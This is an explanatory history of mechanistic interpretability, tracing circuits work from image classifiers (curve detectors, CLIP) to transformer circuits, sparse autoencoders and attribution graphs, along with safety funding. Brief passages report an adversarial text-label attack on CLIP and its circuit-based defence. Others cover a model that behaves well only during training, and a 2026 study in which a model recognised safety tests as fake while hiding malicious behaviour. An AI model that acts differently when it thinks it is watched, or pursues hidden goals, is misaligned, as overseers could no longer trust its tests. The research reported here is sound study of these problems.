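The team took several of its tests from research on animal vision. Neuroscientists had long recorded which pictures excite a cell, shown it artificial shapes, and plotted its response as a shape rotates, which produces a tuning curve. The drawn-curve experiments follow earlier ones on curve-detecting cells in the brain. Olah and colleagues thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for criticising them in 2019 for not using tuning curves, and for stressing that related neurons should be studied as families. They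 also gave an informal talk on the work at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience.

The idea of circuit motifs came from systems biology, where Uri Alon and others had used motifs to understand the networks of genes and proteins inside cells. The team's examples were families of rotated copies, as with curves, and the merging of separate cases, as with dog heads. The team suspected that motifs might eventually matter more than any single circuit, because understanding a motif would help with every circuit that contains it.

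Neither influence has much to do with mainstream vision research or with worries about AI, but the team's starting tools and the network it studied came from computer vision.

### The same features in other networks

Universality had the least support of the three claims, and the team called its evidence "anecdotal". The team had seen curve detectors in four networks of different designs, including AlexNet, and in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects.

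*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less obvious feature in the same networks, neurons that respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. This often happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background, so the neurons help to find boundaries. Animal brains were already known to have curve detectors, but Olah had never heard anyone predict high-low frequency detectors. He liked the example because it shows that researchers can find things they weren't looking for. Some neuroscientists told the team that brains might contain such detectors too. Finding them there would strongly support universality, because the prediction would have come from an artificial network.

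Earlier researchers had shown that neurons in different networks often have highly correlated activations. *Zoom In* doesn't accept this as proof, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would also be correlated. It says that a proper test would identify the same features in several layers of several networks and then compare the weights between those features. In the 2021 interview, Olah spoke as if the result were already known, saying that different networks were "literally learning the same weights". He gave no measurements, so the more cautious 2020 wording seems the better guide. He also said that the similarity fades in later layers. A network trained on places has detectors for the angle from which a building is seen, but none of the many dog detectors found in other networks.

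### A network that reads labels

In 2021 the team turned to CLIP, a newer OpenAI vision system that learned by matching pictures to their captions. Its early layers had many of the features the team knew from older networks, but its last layers looked unfamiliar. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the work, describes a neuron that responds to photographs of spiders, to the written word "spider", and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man in costume or in drawings. It compares this neuron to a famous 2005 finding in human patients, a brain cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name.

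*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who built CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read. Once the team knew that CLIP used written words to classify pictures, Radford proposed trying to fool it with them, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that this worked. CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a note reading "iPod" stuck to it. Dollar signs drawn over a dog excited a neuron that also responds to piggy banks, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

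Olah thought people overestimated the danger of this trick and suspected that it might have an easy fix. CLIP also had to choose one name from a fixed list, so its answer doesn't show that it failed to recognise the apple. Olah valued the fact that a finding about neurons had led to a definite prediction about behaviour, which makes it less likely that the researchers were fooling themselves.

CLIP also provided the most awkward case for the claim about features in *Zoom In*. It could often identify a photograph as coming from San Francisco, and sometimes from a particular neighbourhood. But the team found no San Francisco neuron, and no combination of simpler ideas such as "California" and "city" that accounted for this. OpenAI suggested that the information might lie along a direction or in "some other more complex manifold", meaning a curved shape in the space of activations. A direction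 would fit the claim, but a curved shape would fit only if the claim were stretched.

### How much the articles discuss safety

The early circuits articles hardly discuss AI safety. *Zoom In* gives no AI-risk motive, and *Curve Detectors* presents itself as a response to disagreement among interpretability researchers about whether neurons are meaningful. It mentions self-driving cars and medical images, but only as areas where people need to trace curves. *Thread* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020) set up the series as a living document that could gain authors as it grew. The open chat channel for circuits was part of *Distill*'s online community rather than a safety organisation's.

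The CLIP work discusses harm, mostly kinds that people outside the safety community also worried about. OpenAI reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI hoped that interpretability would help people find such associations before using a model.

Olah, who led the project, went further in his 80,000 Hours interview and connected the work to catastrophic risk. The interview was for an audience interested in such risks, while the articles were written for machine learning researchers and neuroscientists. He worried about systems that behave correctly for the wrong reasons, such as to obtain reward rather than to help people. He noted that CLIP had neurons for emotions, and thought researchers should watch for signs of social understanding because it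 could make deliberate manipulation possible. He did not think CLIP had reached that point.

*Zoom In* acknowledges people from the safety community, including Evan Hubinger, Daniel Filan and Daniel Dewey, and people who had worked on image classifiers and ways to visualise them, including Christian Szegedy, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune.

### Is finding a curve neuron enough?

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos of Facebook AI Research doubted that this kind of work justified its conclusions. They argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (October 2020) that a striking picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding even if it misrepresents the network. They cited *Zoom In* as an example of work that treats single neurons as building blocks and of work that bases claims on pictures or other qualitative evidence.

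Their main complaint was that showing that something exists is a weak result. A network may contain a curve neuron without needing it. They illustrated this by improving a hypothesis in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network is too vague to test. "Networks contain feature-selective neurons" can be tested, but says nothing about whether those neurons matter. Their strongest version makes two competing predictions:

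- If the network relies on single neurons, removing curve neurons should reduce its accuracy on round objects, and the most selective neurons should cause the biggest drop.
- If it relies on mixtures of neurons, removing a curve direction that runs across many neurons should reduce accuracy by more than removing single neurons does.

The criticism is fair for the dog-head circuit, which rested mainly on pictures and the team's reading of the weights. It is less fair for the curve work, where Cammarata labelled images without seeing the activations and the handmade detector could easily have failed. (*Curve Circuits* appeared three months after the criticism.) But the curve experiments mostly test what makes the neurons fire. They do not measure how much worse InceptionV1 becomes at recognising round objects without those neurons, which is what Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know.

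*Zoom In* had anticipated the criticism that its research was too qualitative, and replied that the discovery of cells was also qualitative and still changed science. That is true, but qualitative observation also led Schwann to his third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, which was wrong.

### Four million curve circuits

A more practical objection was the amount of labour. The team expected the curve neurons to take a week but spent months on them. *Curve Detectors* replies that the basic function of a neuron family is usually clear at a glance and that most families would not need such close study. But a glance provides much weaker evidence than the close study that made the curve work persuasive.

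A language model with 200 billion weights has as many weights as four million curve circuits of 50,000 weights each. The fifty-fold reduction from rotated copies doesn't lower that number, because the work on curves took months even with that reduction.

Besides hoping for clearer features and more human labour, Olah argued that small circuits could serve as axioms do in mathematics. Mathematicians rarely work directly from axioms, but they can trace a doubtful claim back to them. Researchers might likewise study a large network through a coarser map and examine individual weights only where something looked wrong. He was less keen on having AI do the inspection, partly because he liked the idea of humans understanding things and partly because the proposals he had heard combined several immature ideas.

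The axiom comparison is appealing but assumes that a reliable coarser map exists. The 2020 and 2021 articles did not provide one.

### The curve detectors that were missing

Three years later, Gorton (2024) returned to the gaps in the curve family with a new tool, sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained them on five early layers of the same classifier and then repeated the tests from 2020, including the drawn curves.

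Some of the learned features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at several of the angles that had no dedicated neuron. The network already contained this information, spread across neurons that did not look like curve detectors.

Gorton also examined one of the neurons that respond to curves at two angles. It split mainly into three features, one for each angle and one that still responded to both. The third feature could have been real or a fault of the tool. Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many features at once, and the third feature shrank while the two single-angle features grew. This suggests that the neuron was storing two separate curves, although a stronger penalty might also split what is really a single feature in the network.

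The study describes itself as a very early report, and it presents chosen examples without measuring how typical they are. Still, it bears on the original claim that curve detectors cover every orientation, which was not quite true of the ten neurons but looks closer to true for directions. That supports the claim about features as *Zoom In* defined it, and counts against the team's habit of treating neurons as the features.

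### Circuits found by a program

Recent work on image models has moved away from reading weights by hand. Much of it adapts methods from language models to vision transformers, whereas earlier language-model research borrowed from work on vision. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) takes a type of sparse model that researchers had used to trace how early features in a language model affect later ones, and applies it to images.

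Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, search for circuits automatically. They treat a vision transformer as a set of large components and the connections between them. To find the circuit for corgis, their program uses pairs of pictures, one with a corgi and one in which software has removed the dog and filled in the background:

1. Run both pictures through the network and record what every component outputs.
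2. Take one connection and replace the signal it carries for the corgi picture with the signal from the picture without the dog.
3. If the corgi score barely changes, leave that connection out of the circuit. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Repeat for the other connections.

In one transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough to classify pictures of the chosen class almost perfectly. The best rival method needed about ten times as many. This test covered only pictures of the chosen class, so a corgi circuit that labelled every picture "corgi" would also pass. However, combining the circuits for two classes produced a circuit that could tell the classes apart without further training, which is some evidence against that possibility.

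The method also worked against the written-label trick, which still fooled an open version of CLIP. The team found the circuits that carry the text's influence and subtracted the part of their activity that the text had added. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Interfering with random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. Defending against text around the border reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures more, by about seven points. In 2021 Olah had said he knew of no compelling case of interpretability being used to fix a model, and this result is a reasonable candidate.

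"Circuit" has a different meaning here than in *Zoom In*. A curve circuit explains how small curves add up to a larger one. A corgi circuit shows which components matter and how they connect, but each component is a large block of computation that nobody has interpreted.

Żukowska and colleagues also found different circuits for the same class when they repeated the search with different pictures. The overlap was between 0.6 and 0.8, measured as shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 80 would score 80 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.67. The team thinks the network has several partly overlapping ways to recognise a corgi, each sufficient on its own, but an unstable search could produce the same variation. If the team is right, a network may have no single corgi circuit, which would make it harder to compare circuits between networks.

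## From image models to transformers, 2021 to 2026

Olah, Dario Amodei and several OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 and moved their interpretability work from images to large language models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that they made this work a central part of the company's direction.

The stated reasons for the work changed too. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) open *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* with harmful behaviour that developers discover only after a model is in use. They hoped reverse engineering might even help people anticipate safety problems in models not yet built. *Zoom In* had given no such motive a year earlier. The new employer probably explains part of the difference, and so does the subject, because a system that writes text for the public can do more harm than one that identifies dog breeds.

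### What survived the move

The group mostly stopped using optimised pictures. Feature visualization works by adjusting each pixel slightly, but there are no intermediate steps between one word and another. A program can adjust the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model, but the result usually matches no real word. Alex Bäuerle and James Wexler explored a text version of DeepDream in *What does BERT dream of?* (2020), but the approach never became standard for language models. Anthropic's researchers instead built an internal website where they could see which real texts activated a neuron, edit the text and watch the activations change. The change may have done little harm, because the Tübingen experiments had found that people learned more from real photographs than from optimised pictures.

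They kept the ideas of features and circuits, the practice of reading algorithms from weights, and *Distill*'s way of publishing. In December 2021, with the journal on hiatus, Anthropic put the new article on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. It had interactive diagrams, and later a section for outside comments and replications modelled on *Distill*'s. A reference file on the site still contains entries for DeepDream, the deconvnet, the 2013 saliency maps and a 1986 paper on chart design, apparently left over from *Building Blocks*. This suggests that somebody began with the old files, but it doesn't show that the language work drew on those papers.

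Olah is the only one of *Zoom In*'s six authors who also co-wrote the 2021 article, which has 25 authors. Shan Carter, another of the six, had joined the Anthropic work by 2023.

### A channel that every layer shares

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token's position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the list and adds its output to it:

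final list = starting list for the token + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and whatever a layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it. They trace the design to recurrent and "highway" networks from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group and to the later residual networks, which became well known for image recognition. The residual stream therefore has an ancestor in computer vision, but engineers adopted it to make deep networks work better, not for interpretability.

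Because layers only add to the stream, a researcher can calculate how strongly any early layer affects any later one. Suppose an early neuron writes (2, −1) into a stream of two numbers, and a neuron ten layers later reads 3 times the first number plus 1 times the second. The strength of their connection is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, as if a single weight joined them. Researchers could therefore extend the practice of reading weights to connections between distant layers.

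Researchers also couldn't interpret the residual stream one channel at a time, as they had with vision models. Bau's team had found that individual channels were special in an image classifier. But rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights that read and write it to match leaves the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason for any single number in the stream to mean anything, so researchers have to look for meaningful directions instead.

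### Where to look and what to copy

A transformer alternates attention layers with layers of ordinary neurons. Each attention layer contains several heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. Elhage and colleagues separated each head's weights into two parts. The QK circuit determines which earlier positions the head reads from, and the OV circuit determines what the head copies from them and how that affects the prediction.

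output at a position = sum over earlier positions of (share of attention) × (copied information)

The attention shares add up to one. A researcher can run the model once, record the shares, and run it again with them held fixed. In a model with no neuron layers, the scores for the next token then become a weighted sum of the input tokens, apart from a rescaling step that the team set aside. Freezing the attention in this way became important again in 2025.

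The team started with very small models that had one or two attention layers and no neuron layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, had 96 of each. In a one-layer model, the team found a kind of bug by reading the weights. One head raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit linked "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV circuit linked "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Neither circuit involved all three words, so the head also had to favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

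### How an induction head works

Two-layer models could do something more useful. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the model predicts B. The heads responsible are called induction heads, and each depends on a simpler head in the first layer that copies information about the previous token. For the text A B C A, the first layer leaves these notes in the stream:

| Position | Token | Note copied from the position before |
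|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | "comes after A" |
| 3 | C | "comes after B" |
| 4 | A | "comes after C" |

At position 4, the induction head in the second layer then does the following:

1. It compares the current token, A, with the notes at all four positions and finds a match at position 2.
2. It directs most of its attention there. If the match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, the share for position 2 is e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 3), or about 98%.
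3. It copies the token at position 2, which raises the score for B as the next token.

One layer could not do this, because the second head depends on the first head's output. The team observed such heads helping to complete "Dursley" and "Potters" in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book. They then tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still found the earlier copies, although patterns from ordinary English could not help with that text. The weights also had the matching and copying structure that the explanation required.

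The team later found a bug in its software that had affected one diagram. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so their circuit was somewhat more complicated than the article had suggested. The main mechanism was unaffected.

Induction heads had no counterpart in the vision work. A curve detector combines inputs at fixed relative positions, whereas an induction head reads from wherever the match is and can copy almost any token. Some attention heads are partly similar to vision components, since a head that always reads from the previous token does the same job as one position in a convolutional filter. But Elhage and colleagues write that attention heads were "quite different from anything in conv nets and needed a new approach". They also say that much of their mathematics was already known and that language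 researchers had studied attention patterns before them. According to the article's note on contributions, induction heads were discovered by Olah, who had come from vision research.

The neuron layers, which contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, were much harder to interpret. The team had little success finding neurons with a clear meaning. The most likely reason was superposition, which *Zoom In* had proposed to explain why some neurons respond to both dogs and cars.

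### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea on networks small enough to check completely. Each one received a list of made-up features, squeezed it into a shorter list of numbers, and tried to recover the original:

recovered features = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and b is a list of constants. Suppose there are three features and only two numbers to store them in. The best arrangement for equally important, rarely active features is three arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another:

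feature 1 = (1, 0), feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87), feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the stored numbers by the matching entries in that feature's arrow and adds the results. Any two of the arrows give −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two. With b set to zero, the readings are:

| Active features | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After cutting off negatives |
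|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, two are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. Whether this method works well depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active about 2.9% of the time and two or more about 0.03% of the time. If each is present half the time, storing three features this way causes errors in half of all inputs, because two or more are active.

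Training produced the same trade-off. A network that had to store 20 features in five numbers kept only the five most important when the features were always active. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. In larger tests, the features formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. Networks without the cut-off at zero never used superposition. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reported reproducing basic results in comments published with the article.

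This was stronger evidence than *Zoom In* had offered, because it showed that ordinary training can produce superposition and under what conditions. It did not show how much superposition real language models contain. The team was confident that some of the findings would carry over to them but thought the neat geometry might occur only in the toy models.

Vision research was one of several sources for the idea of superposition. Elhage and colleagues trace the earliest mention of superposition in artificial networks to work by Sanjeev Arora and others on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. Arora's group suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings might be the sum of the vectors for its meanings. Researchers studying neurons that respond to unrelated things, many of them in image models, separately reached a similar idea. *Toy Models* also connects superposition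 to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering signals from few measurements, and to theories of how groups of brain cells store information.

The article gives a safety reason for the work. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that it will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Superposition prevents them from making that list by inspecting neurons one by one. The article also describes the toy models as "surprisingly interesting in their own right", so curiosity was still present at a company focused on safety.

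### From the visual cortex to sparse autoencoders

One proposed solution was to leave the model unchanged and search for the overlapping directions after training. The method goes back to 1990s research on animal vision.

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They assumed that an image is a sum of patterns, each with its own strength:

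image = a₁ × pattern 1 + a₂ × pattern 2 + …

Their program learned the patterns by reducing a cost with two parts:

cost = squared error of the rebuilt image + λ × penalty for spreading activity over many patterns

One penalty they tried was the sum of the strengths, ignoring signs. The strengths (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have the same overall length, but the penalty is 2 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second, which pushes the program toward using one strong pattern instead of two weaker ones.

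Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches 16 pixels wide, cut from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest. Most of the patterns came to resemble short edges, much like those that excite cells in the visual cortex, although the program contained no information about edges or brains. An older method, principal components analysis, produced patterns that spread over the whole patch and did not resemble those that excite the cells. The work had funding from the US National Institute of Mental Health.

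A follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), examined codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions, as with three features in two dimensions. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the stored numbers are (0.5, 0.87), and the simple readout gives each feature only half its true strength. Sparse coding instead looks for strengths that rebuild the stored numbers. If negative strengths are not allowed, both (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) rebuild them exactly, because equal amounts of the three arrows cancel. The strengths add up to 2 in the first and 3.5 in the second, so the penalty selects (1, 1, 0), which is correct.

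Neuroscientists generally supposed that brain cells use a sparse code for what the eye sees. Interpretability researchers turned this around, as Elhage and colleagues point out. They treat a network's activations as the dense data and look for a sparse code hidden in them. A sparse autoencoder does this with a small network trained on the activations, h, of a larger one:

feature strengths f = max(0, Eh + c)
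rebuilt activations = Df
cost = squared error + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

E and D are grids of weights and c is a list of constants. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and there can be many more columns than neurons. The network calculates the strengths in one step, which is much faster than searching for the best ones each time but can miss them.

Sparse autoencoders clearly draw on vision science, since *Toy Models* includes Olshausen's early work among the classic algorithms. This influence came more from people who studied the visual cortex than from people who built image classifiers. Engineers also developed many of the methods, and Amodei calls sparse autoencoders an existing technique from signal processing.

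### Larger dictionaries, 2023 and 2024

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, at the AI safety company Conjecture, took up the suggestion in *Toy Models* soon after it appeared. They first tested sparse autoencoders on invented data with known features, and had some success in recovering those features. Sharkey then worked with another group that used the method on real language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes that work.

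Anthropic was working on the same problem. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, they split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which were better units for study than the neurons.

By 2024 the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei's examples are much more abstract than curves or wheels, and include a feature for "genres of music that express discontent". There were too many features to label by hand, so the team had another AI model describe them. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case most had yet to be found.

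Anthropic also showed that it could turn features up or down. When it strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This partly made up for the loss of optimised pictures, since researchers could set a feature directly and observe what the model did.

Anthropic researchers were still developing sparse autoencoders in 2026. *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them valuable and described a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

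### Tracing one answer

Like the activation atlas, a dictionary of features shows what a model can represent but not how it gets from one representation to another. In 2025 Anthropic published two long papers on circuits made of features, *Circuit Tracing* by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the company Goodfire, lists Olah and Carter among Ameisen's co-authors.

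*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, explains the method. The researchers use a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It reads the residual stream at one layer and uses a sparse set of features to predict what the neurons in that layer and every later layer will add. To explain a particular answer, the researchers do the following:

1. Replace the neuron layers with the transcoder's features.
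2. Hold the attention shares and the model's internal rescaling fixed at their values for that text.
3. Add an "error node" at each token and layer for whatever the transcoder got wrong.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, and draw the results as a graph.

The result is an attribution graph. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The graph shows a "Dallas" feature activating a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". *J-Space* (2026), a community article published by Hugging Face, says that the 2025 work also found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning ahead in poetry and using circuits that worked across languages.

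As an example with invented numbers, suppose the Dallas feature adds (2, 1) to a stream of two numbers, and the Texas feature reads 0.5 times the first number minus 0.2 times the second. Dallas then contributes 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. If a "state" feature contributes 0.4, an error node contributes 0.3 and the constant is −0.5, the Texas feature's activation is 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.0. The graph accounts for all of this activation, but 0.3 of it comes from the error node, which nobody has interpreted.

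### The return of the gradient

Each arrow in an attribution graph is calculated from gradients. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives the formula, which uses a Jacobian, a table of slopes, to connect one feature's output to another's input. Saliency maps also use gradients, and in 2020 Olah wanted to distinguish circuits from them. But in 2025, a paper he co-wrote made attribution one of the field's main tools.

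The 2025 version avoids one of the worst problems with saliency maps. Their slopes give only approximate contributions because a classifier's response bends at every neuron's cut-off. The researchers freeze the attention and replace the neuron layers, which removes the bends between one feature and the next, so the contributions are exact within the replacement model.

This method has two drawbacks. The first is that frozen attention leaves out why a head attended where it did. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had already used induction heads to warn that gradients can mislead. In the earlier example, 98% of the attention goes to position 2, and the slope of that share with respect to its match score is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. At a share of 50%, the slope would be 0.25. An ordinary gradient would therefore attribute almost nothing to the first A, even though the match depends on it. Freezing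 the attention avoids this small number, but the graph then shows only that the head copied B, not why it attended to B's position.

The other drawback is that the explanation describes a substitute for the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that for a related method, removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the interpreted part of the circuit depended on the uninterpreted part. A February 2026 post on GreaterWrong argued that training pushes cross-layer transcoders toward learning unfaithful circuits. For example, a model might work in two steps while the transcoder represents both with a single feature, because the sparsity penalty favors using fewer features.

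Attribution graphs also explain only one text at a time. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that Anthropic turned to these graphs mainly to avoid a problem with reading weights directly. When features overlap, the weights show connections between them that play no useful part in the computation. In the triangle, anything that reads feature 2 also appears to have a connection of −0.5 to feature 1. A graph for one text leaves out every feature that isn't active, so most of these false connections disappear. But they remain a problem for any account of the model meant to hold for all texts.

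An attribution graph traces one example at a time, a considerable retreat from 2020, when the Clarity team wanted to read from the weights an algorithm that would hold for every photograph. Its closest precursor in the vision work is probably the clickable display in *Building Blocks*, which also traced one example at a time. Olah and Carter worked on both. Given the resemblance and the shared authors, the display likely had some influence on attribution graphs, although the transcoders and frozen attention came from the language work.

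### Newer tools in 2026

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used gradients in another way. Their Jacobian lens finds words that a language model is inclined to say, now or later, even if it never says them. For each layer they calculate

J = average of the slopes of the final residual stream with respect to this layer's residual stream

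over many positions in 1,000 texts. They multiply a layer's activations by J and use the model's own output step to turn the result into a ranked list of words. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

The averaging makes the lens quite different from a saliency map. If strengthening a direction changes the score for a word by 1.5 in one text, −0.9 in another and 0 in a third, the average is only 0.2, whereas a direction that raises the score by 0.8 in all three averages 0.8. The team also tested its readings by changing the activations, which gives much stronger evidence than a plausible list of words. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test, and removing those representations could bring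 out hidden malicious behaviour. The lens is limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as a refinement of the logit lens, an earlier tool for language models, and take the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), is based on several exchanges with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey. The report changed during those exchanges, partly in response to Dehaene and Naccache's questions. Neuroscientists had similarly criticised and improved the curve-detector work.

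Other researchers are trying to make circuit tracing easier. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a software library that combines the tools for finding and testing feature circuits. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes a way to divide a transcoder's limited number of active features among layers. People also have to sort the features in a graph into meaningful groups, which takes a lot of work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models for this, which Olah had been reluctant to do in 2021. The experiment used one model and 15 reference graphs, and its grouping method ignored where each feature occurred and how features affected one another.

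Researchers have also applied circuit tracing to image generators. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts transcoders to FLUX.1 [schnell], a transformer that produces a picture by gradually removing noise. The transcoders must account for how much noise has been removed so far. Each graph holds for only one prompt because the method freezes attention, as circuit tracing does for text.

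## The safety community's growing part and the dispute over origins, 2021 to 2026

*Distill*'s circuits series on image models ran until April 2021. On 28 May, Anthropic (2021) announced its first large investment, $124 million, and described itself as "an AI safety and research company" that would make large models steerable, interpretable and robust. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, also invested. Both have long supported work on catastrophic AI risk. The announcement listed the circuits and CLIP research among the team's past work, along with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

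Most of the money was for building large AI systems, so the sum is a poor measure of spending on interpretability. Still, work on image classifiers had become part of a safety company's credentials. When Anthropic raised another $580 million, it reported progress in reverse engineering small language models.

### A safety funder pays for reverse engineering

Later in 2021, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million for up to two years to anyone with a suitable project, including academics and people working alone. Interpretability was one of its four research directions. Asya Bergal, one of the organisers, posted the call on the forum LessWrong on 28 October as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*.

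Olah (2021) wrote the interpretability part and made the safety argument that *Zoom In* had left out. Much as in his 2019 case for auditing, he argued that if researchers could translate a network's weights into readable algorithms, auditors might catch problems that nobody had thought to test for. An extreme example would be a model that behaves well only during training and pursues other goals afterwards.

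Nearly all his evidence came from vision. He estimated that researchers had reverse engineered about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons, which would be roughly 3,000 of its 10,000 channels. No other modern network had been reverse engineered to nearly that extent. He proposed the goal of fully reverse engineering an ImageNet classifier or a language model, so a funder worried about AI catastrophe was offering to pay for more work on image classifiers.

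Olah also used bias, a concern he shared with many mainstream researchers, as a stand-in for a wider class of safety problems. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, an auditor will suspect bias. Polysemantic neurons would make such a pattern harder to recognise.

The awards followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) put the total at $14,459,002, which Open Philanthropy later raised to $15,700,072. Both sums cover all the research directions, and only five of the 23 recipients on the later list worked on interpretability. They included David Bau, who had led Network Dissection, and the vision researcher Ruth Fong. Safety money had reached people from mainstream vision research, though the grants don't show that their own reasons for doing the work had changed. Bau later received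 another $562,128 for research on language models. Open Philanthropy separately gave $737,000 to a group led by Atticus Geiger for interpretability research, teaching materials and mentoring.

### Training newcomers

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for a few months. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for its first cohort in November 2021 and $2,047,268 for its third a year later. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023) lists a further $2,641,368 in November 2023. Including the grants for the second and fourth cohorts, the total was about $7.6 million in two years.

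MATS covers AI safety in general, but interpretability became its most popular subject. According to MATS's *Winter 2023*, the winter 2022–23 cohort had 58 fellows, some of whom ran a study group on mechanistic interpretability. The following winter, the organisers accepted 63 of 429 applicants, and 52% of the final presentations involved interpretability. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the organisers said they planned to reduce interpretability's dominance.

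The organisers also described their ideal applicant, who would want a career in AI safety "to mitigate catastrophic risk". This is much better evidence of motive than anything in the early vision papers, because the programme looked for that motive when choosing people. Money seems to have mattered less. In a survey of earlier participants, 35% said they would have taken part for free, and the average person would have accepted $2,160 a month, less than half of the $4,800 offered that winter. (People who had enjoyed the programme may have answered generously, and nobody surveyed those whom the pay had put off.)

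A few mentors were very influential. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote Anthropic's 2021 transformer article and now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, mentored 50 junior researchers in three years, mostly through MATS. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, he counted more than 30 resulting papers and seven former scholars doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. Another former scholar, Joseph Bloom, became head of model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

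Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability researchers shared their work on blogs, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing at all, because better understanding might speed up dangerous AI.

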